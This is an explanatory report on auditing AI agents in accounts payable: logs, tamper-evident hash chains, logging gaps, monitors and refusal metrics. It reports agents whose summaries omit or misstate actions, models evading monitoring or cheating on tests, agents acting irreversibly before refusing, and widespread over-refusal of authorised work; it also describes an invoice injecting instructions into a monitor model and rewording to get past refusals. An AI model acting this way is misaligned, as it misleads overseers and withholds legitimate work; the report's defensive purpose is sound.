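For run R-20418, the assistant might write, "Invoice matched to order 7718. Supplier details checked and payment prepared." A manager who reads only this summary will not learn about the riskiest step in the run, a change to the supplier's bank account, even though nothing in the summary is plainly false.

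Summaries can also be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an assistant operates a web browser and describes its steps in text beside screenshots. One participant was ordering a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The assistant wrote that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

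The best evidence of an action is a record from the system where it takes effect, such as the shop's cart in the pizza order or the accounting system in accounts payable. Even a tool result in the run log is weaker evidence, because a badly written tool can return "success" before the accounting system has saved anything. For payments and bank details, software should read the record again after the change and log what it finds.

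Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. If the accounts-payable assistant could not open the purchase order, it might report a matched invoice without mentioning the failure. The failed call would still be in the run log, provided the software writes the log.

Visible reasoning, the text a model writes while working on a problem, may also be becoming a less complete record. In tests where models were explicitly told to evade monitoring, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, partly because the newer model can solve problems with fewer written steps.

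### OpenAI's compliance logs

OpenAI launched its Compliance Logs Platform on 11 December 2025 as a way for companies to export records of what happens in their workspaces. For workspace agents, according to OpenAI, the events include:

- the creation, completion or failure of a run
- messages that the agent writes
- connector calls, with separate events for the request and the completion
- the use of skills, which are stored procedures that an agent can follow
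- changes to the triggers that start runs
- the reading, writing and deletion of memory

Elastic lists the fields an investigator can expect to find. A stable run identifier links later events to the same run. Other fields record what started the run (a person, schedule or outside application), the connector and action, the completion status, and a failure message. One field records whether the agent determined that a call required asking someone a question first, but the list has no separate field for the person who answered.

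The field list for the agent log also omits the arguments of connector calls, so an auditor might learn that the assistant changed a bank account but not which number it entered. OpenAI's application log records the input of requests to connected apps and any items they return, so it may contain the missing number. It would be wise to confirm this with a test run, especially for runs that no user starts.

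The platform delivers events as JSONL files, with one event per line. Nobody can alter a file after OpenAI has written it. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* distinguishes this append-only log from a second interface that returns current data. An administrator can use the second interface to check an agent's present settings, but needs the log to find out what the agent did in the past.

Customers have to download the log files themselves. OpenAI (2025) provides sample scripts that list the files for one type of event after a given time and download each one. OpenAI keeps the files for up to 30 days, so a company that never downloads them cannot investigate a payment from the previous quarter. The audit log also records access to the files. A sample entry that Elastic publishes shows that a program listed the workspace's log files, with the time and the address the request came from.

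Each file covers roughly ten minutes, and OpenAI states that 99 per cent of events appear in the log within 30 minutes. If the accounts-payable assistant handles its 1,000 invoices in an eight-hour day, it processes about 60 more in those 30 minutes. A rule that searches the log for fraud can therefore limit the damage, but the approval queue has to stop the first bad payment.

The delay also affects how staff should write such rules. With five tool calls per invoice and two events per call, the assistant produces 10,000 events a day, and up to 100 of them could take longer than 30 minutes to arrive. A rule that treats a call as failed when its completion is missing after 30 minutes will sometimes raise a false alarm. Waiting an hour or two does little harm when the purpose is to find broken connectors.

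OpenAI delivers each event "at least once". Systems of this kind send an event again when they cannot confirm that it arrived, which protects against losses but creates duplicates. If the event for payment P-3307 arrives twice, a program that only counts events will report two payments of $6,200, and someone may spend an hour looking for the second. Both copies have the same event identifier, so the program can discard one. If the assistant had prepared the payment twice, the two events would have different identifiers. The program should therefore remove duplicates by identifier and never by comparing the amount and the supplier, because that would hide an actual double payment.

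### What vendors leave out on purpose

DataStax, which makes database software, deliberately leaves the arguments of an agent's tool calls out of its logs because they could contain secrets such as passwords. It records the name of each tool, where the tool comes from and whether the call succeeded, failed or was denied. That is reasonable for a log that many engineers can read, but the log would be nearly useless for investigating a changed bank account. A finance department could instead record the arguments of a few chosen tools and mask most of each account number, as in the table above.

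Size limits also remove detail. According to Workato's *Activity audit log file details and sample data*, if an exported file of automated process records is larger than 40 MB, it still contains the user, the process and the time, but a short notice replaces the individual steps. Most invoice runs would stay far below the limit. A faulty run, which an investigator would most want to read, might exceed it by repeating the same call thousands of times.

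### Showing that nobody altered the log

An employee who has diverted a payment may try to change the log afterwards. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code like the digest that protects an approved call from changes. The software calculates the code for each event from the event itself and the code before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

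Here eₙ is the text of the nth event, H is the hash function, hₙ is the resulting code, and ‖ joins the two texts. Each code depends on the one before it, so the last code depends on every event in the log.

In a toy version with numbers, each code is the last two digits of the sum of the event and seven times the previous code. Starting from 0, the events 12, 45 and 30 give the codes 12, 29 and 33. If someone changes 45 to 46, the codes become 12, 30 and 40, and the last one no longer matches the stored 33. A forger could restore the 33 by also changing the last event from 30 to 23. With a real hash function, such as SHA-256, finding a substitute like that is practically impossible.

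It is easier for the forger to alter the event and then recalculate every later code. To guard against this, the company must regularly copy the latest code to a place that the people who run the log cannot change, such as the auditors' system. If the software sends the code every hour, a forger can rewrite only the events since the last copy undetected. Recalculating the chain up to that copy will reveal any earlier change or deletion.

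A failed check proves that someone or something altered the log, and if the old codes survive, the first mismatch shows where. To restore the original text, the company needs a second copy. An unalterable file at a vendor gives similar protection as long as the company trusts the vendor. After downloading the files, the company has to protect its own copies, and it can do that with a hash chain, which takes few resources.

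### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain cannot protect an event that the software never wrote. OpenAI (2026) describes how this happened on its API Platform, which developers use to access its models. During a migration in November 2025, one service lacked a setting needed to publish audit events, and the events were lost. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alarm for a fall in the number of events. It learned of the problem only when customers reported it on 19 February 2026, and fixed it that evening.

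The loss affected 18 types of administrative event, including the creation and deletion of users and access keys. OpenAI began rebuilding some of the entries from other data, but could not recover who had made each change. For six types of update, it could reconstruct only the latest change to each item. The lost events were not records of agent runs, but losing the record of who created an access key could block an investigation just as completely as losing a run log. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* calls this log immutable, which means that events cannot be changed once they are in the log, but does not guarantee that every event is recorded.

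In August 2025 a flaw came to light in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office software, that allowed access to files without a complete audit record. *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (OECD, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw but did not notify customers. TonyRedmond's forum post *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) confirms that the records now include details of the SharePoint files that Copilot reviewed. If the records from before the fix have no entry for a file, that is not good evidence that nobody opened it.

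A separate gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found that four kinds of administrative change went unlogged from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. The changes concerned the sharing, authentication, logging and publication of agents. Microsoft had fixed all four by early October, but two later became unreliable again in her tests. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers told her that they could not reproduce the problem. Knowles works for Datadog, which sells log monitoring, but any customer can copy her method. She made known changes to a test agent, waited 24 hours for late entries, and compared the log with Microsoft's list of expected events.

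OpenAI now monitors for unexpected drops in each type of event. A company can do the same with its own copy of the logs, although the method works badly for rare events. If the accounts-payable assistant changes three bank accounts a day on average and the changes are independent, the probability of a day without any is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. Such a day would occur about once a month even with nothing wrong. Two in a row have a probability of about 0.25 per cent and are worth investigating. Tool calls number 5,000 a day, so even an hour without one during working time is suspicious.

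Comparing the log with another system is a stronger check. If the accounting system shows nine bank account changes under the assistant's login this week and the run log contains eight, one change is missing from the log. The comparison also finds gaps that have existed since the first day, which cause no drop in volume. It takes a few minutes a week per tool, so a company can start with the tools that move money.

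### Three studies of people reading traces

A complete log helps only if people can find the errors in it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies on this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies, and the third used new participants.

In the first study, people used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once and could intervene while it worked. Excluding attempts that timed out or failed for technical reasons, the results were wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 searches for tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 calculations of whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In six of the aquarium calculations, the assistant could not find the youth price and estimated it. Half of the people affected noticed, and none of them arrived at the correct answer. Participants found the display long and repetitive, and many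 looked mainly at the final result, opening the details only if something seemed odd.

For the second study, the researchers built three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the assistant's main actions in order. A text with citations linked each claim to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the assistant had made. Participants then judged finished tasks.

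| Display | Wrong answers that people identified | Mean time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 542 seconds |

Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences, but the participants' reasons are still informative. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this because it shows the steps, and an assistant can take every sensible step and still misread a price in one of them. But people also struggled when a display showed too little of the process. They went back to the full trace more often with the specification than with the other two displays.

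The third study combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking on a requirement took the reader to the matching text and screenshot, and an icon marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown. Each person judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
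| Mean time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Mean confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the redesigned display, compared with 35 with the original. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgements came from people no longer rejecting right answers, so the redesign did not help anyone catch more errors. People found errors about 40 seconds faster, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for that effect includes zero. The interval for the rise in people's confidence only just excludes zero.

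The study had so few participants that it may have missed a real improvement in accuracy from the redesign. The rise in confidence is still a concern, because a reviewer who misses an error but feels unsure may ask a colleague, whereas one who feels sure will move on. The results resemble those of Hossain and colleagues' experiment on approval screens, in which a statement of consequences saved time compared with a full log but may not have prevented more unsafe approvals.

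Some of the false confidence may come from the icons, which the researchers prepared by hand from the assistant's own account. If the assistant had wrongly reported that it met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark, so participants saw the assistant's claim in a more convincing form. They could also redo the tasks themselves in a browser, which may have helped them equally with both displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday work.

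### Arranging the log for a reader

The specification is worth keeping for accounts payable, where most requirements are the same for every invoice and ordinary software can check many of them against the run log. A green mark then means that two recorded numbers agree, whatever the assistant wrote. For run R-20418, the screen might show:

| Requirement | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice and the order have the same amount | Met | Both $6,200 |
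| The payment goes to the account on file when the run began | Contradicted | 4471 on file; payment to 9026 |
| Someone confirmed the new account by phone | Unknown | The clerk's comment; no phone record |
| The goods have arrived | Unknown | No search for a delivery note in this run |

The last row is there because participants repeatedly asked to see what the assistant had looked for and not found, and which choices it had made. A list of actions cannot show that one is missing unless the expected actions were specified in advance. Here the software can compare the run with the company's list of checks and find that nobody looked for a delivery note.

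Readers should be able to click any row to see the events behind it, as in the third study. The assistant's summary can go at the bottom. It helps readers understand what the assistant was trying to do, and those who have already seen the contradicted requirement will be less inclined to trust "supplier details checked". It is unknown whether this arrangement would help clerks catch more errors, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested marks based on the assistant's account, not on independent records.

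### Models that search logs for faults

At 1,000 runs a day, people can read only a small share of the logs, so a second AI model may read the rest and flag runs that look wrong. Simple rules should be applied first because ordinary code can find every account change made without approval, uses almost no computing power, and gives the same answer each time. A model is more useful for faults that are hard to define in advance, such as an assistant that edits a supplier record to make an invoice match.

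The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to find attempts at cheating in its tests of AI models. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by running it on cheating that people had already found by hand. Because the monitor may still have missed some cheating, AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. In one case, AISI had accidentally set up an impossible test, and the model tried to reach the testing infrastructure by running code on an outside service. This set off a security alert but caused no damage.

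A company can follow the same procedure. Suppose it collects 50 runs with known errors and the monitor flags 40 of them. The estimated miss rate is 20 per cent, but with only 50 cases the true rate could plausibly be from 11 to 33 per cent. If staff confirm 12 faulty runs among those the monitor flags in a month, the actual number of faulty runs that month is probably about 15, with a range of roughly 13 to 18. These estimates hold only if the faults in real runs resemble those in the collection, since a monitor tuned on duplicate invoices, for example, may miss most forged ones.

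False alarms determine how much work the monitor creates. If 5 of 1,000 daily runs contain an error, a monitor that catches 80 per cent of them finds 4. If it also flags 2 per cent of the other 995, staff receive about 20 false alarms, and only one flagged run in six contains an error. A stricter setting might cut the false alarms to 5 and the errors found to 3. Staff would then read 8 runs a day instead of 24 and miss one more error. That may be worthwhile for small errors, but the company should keep the more sensitive setting for bank account changes.

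The monitor can also be manipulated, because it reads text from the same strangers as the assistant. A fraudulent invoice could contain an instruction for the model checking the log to classify the run as routine. The monitor's only tool should be flagging runs, and it should never be able to clear a run that a simple rule has flagged. It should also receive the recorded calls and results as well as the assistant's summary, or it will miss whatever the summary leaves out.

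## Measuring refusals and blocked requests

An accounts-payable assistant processes 1,000 invoices a day, and usually ten end without a result. Today the dashboard shows thirty. The head of accounts payable can't tell from that number alone whether the model has become more cautious, a filter has changed or the accounting system was briefly down, and a different person has to fix each of these.

### Eight kinds of unfinished work

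| What happened | Signal that records it | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | Often only the text of its reply | Whoever writes the assistant's instructions or chooses the model |
| Block by a content filter | A code in the response, or the filter's own count | The filter's administrator or its provider |
| Denial by a permission rule | The denied tool call in the run log | The administrator who sets permissions |
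| Block by an automatic reviewer | The reviewer's decision or an error code | The security team |
| Rejection by a person | The decision in the approval queue | The process owner, if reviewers reject too much |
| Hand-over to staff | An escalation event | The process owner |
| Technical failure | An error code or a timeout | The engineers who run the connector or service |
| Work silently left undone | None | The developers, once somebody notices |

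Suppose 21 of the thirty are blocks by a content filter that usually stops one invoice a day. Twenty of the blocked invoices come from a security firm that billed each of the company's branches for a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into the company's systems. Rewriting the assistant's instructions won't help, because the filter works outside the model. The company can report the mistake to the filter's provider and have a clerk enter the twenty invoices in the meantime.

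Silent omissions are the hardest to count. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes empty responses, in which the model returns no text and no tool call, typically after a tool result. These responses still carry the code for a normal completion, so processing of an invoice could stop there without any error in the log. Software can find such cases by comparing totals. If 1,000 invoices arrived and the records account for 998, two are missing. The same check finds failed invoices that the assistant left out of its summary.

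A dashboard should also count invoices separately from events. If the assistant makes the same forbidden call five times, the log contains five denials but only one unfinished invoice. If a clerk then takes over the invoice and completes it, no invoice is left unfinished, but the denials still explain why a clerk had to do the work.

### What vendors' signals mean

Anthropic's API returns the code "refusal" when a safety classifier, a filter separate from Claude, stops a response. When Claude itself declines, the reply arrives as ordinary text, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. A chart of "refusal" codes therefore shows the classifier's blocks but omits Claude's own refusals.

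OpenAI's interface uses the word "refusal" differently, so a company that uses both vendors can't simply add up their refusals. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a "refusal" field that contains the explanation when the model declines for safety reasons, and separate codes for a content filter and for a response that reached its length limit.

Error rates are also an unreliable measure of blocked requests. Anthropic's filter blocks arrive as successful responses, and a blocked request in a batch counts as "succeeded". OpenAI's misalignment monitoring, which automatically reviews an agent's reasoning and actions, can return an error labelled as an invalid request. A dashboard that tracks only errors therefore misses Anthropic's blocks and makes OpenAI's look like technical faults.

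An automatic retry after a technical fault is often harmless, but OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns against retrying work that the reviewer has stopped. The reviewer works in parallel with the agent, so an action may finish before the block takes effect. The alert confirms only that OpenAI registered the block, not that execution stopped, so someone should check whether a supplier record has already changed.

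A block can also go uncounted when a second model completes the request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an optional setting for this, and the second model may be one the company has never tested. The final response has an ordinary completion code, and the block appears only in a marker inside the response and in a list of attempts. For about an hour after the block, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the second model. Those responses have no marker because no model declined the requests.

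Anthropic's filters sort blocks into five categories, and legitimate work can set off at least four of them. If a request is blocked before any output arrives, Anthropic charges for it only in the three categories where it measures few false alarms. Blocks for "cyber" and general harms are free at that stage, which suggests looking there first for wrongly blocked work. Blocked requests about the invoices for penetration tests would probably fall under "cyber".

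The "reasoning_extraction" filter stops requests for the model's internal reasoning, and a field named "reasoning" in a tool's input can trigger it. A developer might add such a field to every approval request so that reviewers can see why the assistant proposes an action. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation or the evidence instead. It doesn't recommend a second model for this category, so the developer has to change the prompt.

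Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, offers configurable filters called Guardrails. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists separate counts for interventions, errors on the customer's side, errors on Amazon's side, and throttled requests, which the system rejected because there were too many. Throttled requests count neither as invocations nor as errors, so the intervention and error rates could both look normal while the system is overloaded. A block by the model's provider appears in the model's response, not in these counts, as AWS shows for one of Anthropic's models, so it has to be collected separately.

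Copilot Studio shows administrators how many queries content moderation has blocked, and it sorts conversations into resolved, escalated and abandoned. According to Microsoft, a conversation can count as resolved without the user's confirmation if the agent's logic determines that it was. An employee who gives up after a refusal might therefore be counted as having a resolved conversation. A more useful view groups the past week's unanswered queries by topic and lets staff download the identifiers of the conversations behind each group.

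OpenAI's April 2026 list of logged events for workspace agents includes no refusal event. A run in which the agent declines to process an invoice could appear as completed, so a company using these agents has to look for refusals in the agents' messages.

Some blocks are not recorded in the customer's systems. In the forum thread *ChatGPT App MCP tool calls blocked by OpenAI safety checks*, developers describe harmless tool calls that ChatGPT stopped before they reached the developers' tool servers, which logged nothing. These are user reports, and the cause has not been confirmed. A company that counts blocks only on its own server would see fewer calls and might conclude that people had stopped using the tool.

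### When the reply and the action disagree

A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still act on it when it has tools. Gupta (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models the same harmful requests with and without tools. Between 10 and 52 per cent of the requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. A company that tests a model only in chat may therefore overestimate how often its assistant will refuse.

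An assistant can also refuse after it has already acted. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that take an irreversible step and then report that they cannot proceed. One cancelled a traveller's flight before finding that there was no suitable replacement. In accounts payable, the assistant might change a bank account, then notice that the email looks forged and end with a sensible warning. A program that checks only the warning would count this as a correct refusal. It should count a refusal as correct only if the reply declines the task and the run log contains no call that carries it out.

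Conversely, an assistant may answer even though a tool has declined. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested this with questions that the searched documents couldn't answer. When the search tool declined and explained why, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer in 83.7 per cent of cases on average, up from 24.4 per cent with an ordinary search tool. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the share rose only from 1.4 to 3.2 per cent. Dashboards should therefore count permission denials from the tool calls, not from the final answers.

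### Two error rates

A refusal can be wrong in two ways, and each needs its own rate:

Wrongful refusal rate = legitimate requests refused ÷ all legitimate requests

Missed refusal rate = harmful requests fulfilled ÷ all harmful requests

Suppose the company tests an old and a new model on the same 1,000 requests. The set deliberately includes more doubtful cases than the company sees on a normal day, and staff have decided in advance that the assistant should refuse 20 of the requests. One of these asks it to split a large payment so that each part stays below the approval limit.

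| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 50 | 30 |
| Rightly refused | 18 | 12 |
| Wrongly refused | 32 | 18 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 2 | 8 |
| Wrongful refusal rate | 32 ÷ 980 = 3.3% | 18 ÷ 980 = 1.8% |
| Missed refusal rate | 2 ÷ 20 = 10% | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% |

A chart of total refusals shows a 40 per cent fall, and employees would notice that the new model refuses fewer of their requests. The new model also fulfils four times as many harmful requests. If a wrongful refusal costs $10 in extra work and a fulfilled harmful request costs $2,000, the new model saves $140 by wrongly refusing 14 fewer requests but loses $12,000 by fulfilling six more harmful ones.

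The losses will be that high only if nothing else stops the harmful requests. If the approval queue catches five of the eight, only three do damage. The missed refusal rate is still 40 per cent for the model, but it is 15 per cent for the whole system. The system's rate determines the losses, while the model's rate shows how much the system relies on a possibly tired clerk to catch harmful requests.

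### Looking for missed refusals among fulfilled requests

Wrongful refusals are easier to find than missed refusals, because somebody can read the refused requests and the people affected often complain. Missed refusals look like successful work. In the example, 36 per cent of the old model's refusals were correct, compared with 40 per cent of the new model's. An auditor who read only the refusals would not see the missed ones, and would conclude that the new model had improved in every respect.

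The eight missed cases are among the 970 requests that the new model fulfilled, so staff have to sample those. A purely random sample is inefficient, since 100 fulfilled requests would contain fewer than one missed case on average. Sampling more heavily where a mistake would be expensive works better. Suppose 100 of the 970 requests involve a new bank account or a first payment, and these include six of the missed cases. Staff could read all 100, plus a random tenth of the other 870, for a total of 187 requests. They would find all six missed cases in the first group and, on average, 0.2 of the two in the second. If they count each missed case found in the second group as ten, their estimate of the total averages eight.

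The people who read the sample should not see whether a filter or automatic reviewer raised a concern, because they might simply agree. A second person should label some of the same requests independently. If the two often disagree about what the assistant should have refused, the company needs a clearer rule before it can measure either rate.

### How often models refuse legitimate work

Recent research suggests that AI assistants often refuse authorised tasks that look risky. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 combinations of models and surrounding software on 1,000 families of tasks. Tasks in the same family have similar tools and workflows, but one version looks risky and is authorised, while another looks routine and is unauthorised. An equivalent pair in accounts payable would be changing forty bank accounts on the finance director's written order and changing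 one without authority.

| Model | Risky-looking authorised tasks completed | Safe on routine-looking unauthorised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

Completion rates don't measure refusals directly, because a model can also fail by making a mistake. The "uncensored" version of Qwen, altered to refuse less, completed 90.2 per cent of the authorised tasks, against 37.1 per cent for the ordinary version, so inability is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The uncensored version also let through far more of the unauthorised tasks. Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as many authorised tasks, so not all of GPT-5.5's caution was necessary for its level of safety.

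*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measured excessive refusal in 13 models, using long conversations that averaged 14.7 turns. Each result was classed as safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, excessive refusal or indeterminate, a category that keeps technical failures out of the other four. Excessive refusal ranged from 7 to 33 per cent and unsafe completion from 2 to 58 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rates of both, and Mistral Large 3 had the highest, so a model that refuses many legitimate requests may still be unsafe. Many of the conversations included deliberate attacks, so the percentages would be different for ordinary work such as handling invoices, but the comparison between models is useful to a company choosing one.

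Refusals can also depend on the text an assistant handles, even when the task is harmless. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) studies models that decline to translate, rephrase or analyse sensitive text. An assistant asked only to copy the amount from a pesticide supplier's invoice might decline for the same reason. Staff can test for this by resending the invoice with a harmless product name.

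### Recognising a refusal automatically

Many refusals are returned as ordinary text, so a program has to recognise them before it can count them. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three methods: searching for typical phrases, using a classifier trained on refusals, and asking a general-purpose model to judge each reply.

Phrase search takes little computing power but can miss most refusals. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that, in a test with 50 replies, phrase search found 36 per cent of the refusals, while a classifier model found 84 per cent. Phrase search raised no false alarms, but the classifier wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the replies that were not refusals. At a 36 per cent detection rate, a dashboard count of 18 refusals would mean that about 50 had occurred. Phrase search does better on some material. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026)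 found that phrase search agreed with people on 90.0 per cent of replies, compared with 96.3 per cent for a classifier called WildGuard.

Refusal phrases also go out of date. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in 0 to 4 per cent. A dashboard that searches for "I'm sorry" could therefore show refusals almost vanishing after an upgrade, even though none of the 16 models complied, fully or partly, with more than 38 per cent of the harmful requests.

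Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge whether a model had complied, and it agreed with people in 95 of 100 cases. They instructed it to judge the content each reply provided, because some replies contain a refusal followed by the answer. GPT-5.5 refused to classify 0.5 per cent of the replies. A program should list such cases separately for a person to read, because otherwise the statistics may omit the most alarming requests.

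Partial refusals cause the most disagreement in labelling. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 95.8 per cent agreement overall but only 48.6 per cent on partial refusals. The accounts-payable assistant might book two lines of an invoice and decline the third. Neither "refusal" nor "success" fully describes that result, so it needs its own category.

The reason given for a refusal helps staff find the right remedy, but some refusals give none. In Li and colleagues' study, 70 per cent of refusals cited ethics or harm and 23 per cent gave no reason. Other refusals mention a missing tool, which an administrator may be able to provide. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B cited both a missing tool and ethics or harm for about 12 per cent of harmful prompts. Adding the tool would then remove only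 one of the two obstacles, and it might be the one that was keeping the company safe.

### Teams, languages and tools

An overall refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of users. Suppose 880 of the 980 legitimate requests in the example are in English and 100 are in Polish, and the new model wrongly refuses 8 and 10 of them respectively. The overall rate is 1.8 per cent, but the rate is 0.9 per cent for English and 10 per cent for Polish. If the company takes on more Polish suppliers and the Polish share of requests doubles, the overall rate rises to about 2.8 per cent without any change in the model. A phrase search with an English word list would miss the Polish refusals, making the rate look lower for Polish than for English.

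Breaking refusals down by tool often reveals the cause faster. If nearly all of them occur when the assistant is supposed to email a supplier, the tool's description and the instructions for writing emails are worth checking first. A rise in one team may come from a new kind of work. If the assistant suddenly stops working for every team, that suggests a shared cause, such as the provider blocking the whole organisation. OpenAI warns that it may temporarily revoke an entire organisation's access over suspicious use if the organisation does not give each user a separate identifier.

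The dashboard should show counts beside percentages so that managers can see when a rate comes from a small group. A manager can learn almost nothing from a refusal rate of 20 per cent if it represents one refusal among five requests.

### Changes after an update

An assistant's refusal rate can jump even if no one at the company has changed anything. On 2 April, Xinyu He (2026) reported on a Microsoft forum that a model on the Azure cloud had begun to decline every message, even "hi", with no change to the code or instructions, and asked how to turn off content filtering if that was the cause. The reply, six days later, began with how to find an identifier for the request. Xinyu He would not have needed to ask about filtering if the log had shown whether the refusals came from the model or a filter.

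The best protection is to run a fixed set of requests with known right answers before and after each update. Both versions then get the same requests, so a change in the mix of invoices can't explain a difference in their results. The company should also rerun the set when the software around the model changes. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 completed 28.1 per cent of the authorised tasks that looked risky in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 36.6 per cent in OpenClaw, with almost the same safety score in both.

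### When people try again

An employee whose request fails will often reword it. If the fifth attempt succeeds, the log contains four refusals and one fulfilled request, a refusal rate of 80 per cent, even though the employee got the result. The dashboard should group attempts at the same task and show the number of attempts and the final outcome. Grouping also prevents a single block from inflating the count. Anthropic warns that after its filter stops a response, the conversation will keep producing refusals unless the software removes or rewords the offending part or clears the history.

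An employee who succeeds after repeated attempts may have had a legitimate request all along and lost time to the refusals, or may have found wording that gets around a justified refusal. OpenAI states that new wording does not change whether a request is allowed, but it can change what the model does. In Asif and colleagues' tests, simulated attackers adapted each message to the agent's last answer, for example by claiming that a manager had already approved the action. A fulfilled request that follows several refusals is therefore one of the best candidates for human review.

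For the accounts-payable assistant, the person trying again may be a fraudster who sends the same invoice with a different covering note. Grouping by sender would miss this if the emails come from new addresses. Grouping by the bank account on the invoice is more reliable.

### Why a low refusal rate is a bad target

A manager whose bonus depends on a low refusal rate can most easily reach it without improving the assistant, by loosening a filter, instructing the model to comply whenever possible, or relabeling refusals as hand-overs. The rate can also fall because employees stop asking for things the assistant has refused before. A high refusal rate is no better as a target, because an assistant that declines every doubtful invoice leaves that work to the clerks.

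Liu and colleagues' scoring method is harder to game. Their test has 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail, so that the agent should complete one and decline the other or ask for clarification. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of the pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50 per cent.

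A finance department can write its own pairs of test requests from past invoices. One request might refer to an open purchase order and the other to an order the buyer cancelled the day before. The assistant passes if it prepares the first payment, declines to prepare the second, and tells a clerk why it declined.

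## Inspecting and correcting what an assistant remembers

A fixed set of test requests can miss faults that develop later, because the assistant's memory changes between tests. If the accounts-payable assistant stores a false note about a supplier on Monday, it may mishandle that supplier's invoices from Tuesday on, even though its model, instructions and permissions haven't changed. Staff have to see what the assistant has stored to find the cause.

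### What persists between runs

| Kind of memory | In accounts payable | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved fact | "Supplier 1175 bills freight separately" | Edit or delete the entry |
| Summary of past work | "Most October mismatches came from freight" | Correct the facts behind it, then rewrite it |
| Standing instruction | "Write to suppliers in formal English" | Change the instruction in the settings |
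| File | A price list saved in an earlier run | Replace the file |
| Search index | A searchable copy of old supplier emails | Remove the email and update the index |

ChatGPT's memory draws on a similar mixture. OpenAI lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail.

Some of what an assistant remembers changes without anyone editing it. According to Microsoft, Microsoft 365 Copilot keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, but it may update or discard details it infers from past chats. An administrator investigating an odd answer from last month may therefore not find the detail behind it. A mistake in one chat can also affect the next one straight away. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude used to summarise conversations after they ended, but since August 2026 it has added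 topics to memory during the conversation.

### How an entry reaches the model

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for developers who build their own agents. A developer can attach a memory store, which is a collection of text documents, to a session (roughly a run). According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the software presents the store to the model as a folder and adds a short description of it to the model's instructions. The rest happens through ordinary tool calls:

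1. In one run, the model writes a note to a file in the folder.
2. In a later run, the model reads the description and opens the file.
3. The software returns the text, and the model uses it to choose its next step.

The text need not show whether anyone ever checked the note.

A store holds at most 2,000 entries. If the accounts-payable assistant wrote one note per invoice, it would fill the store in two days. Attempts to add entries would then fail, but the old entries would stay readable, including any incorrect ones.

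In other products, the software selects memories and inserts them without a tool call. Willison objected to this in ChatGPT and preferred Claude's search of past chats, which showed users when and how Claude was looking something up. OpenAI has since made its system easier to inspect. According to a release note of 5 May, which Devicebase reproduces in *Memory sources and more personalized responses in ChatGPT* (2026), users on the consumer plans can see what information helped to personalise a response.

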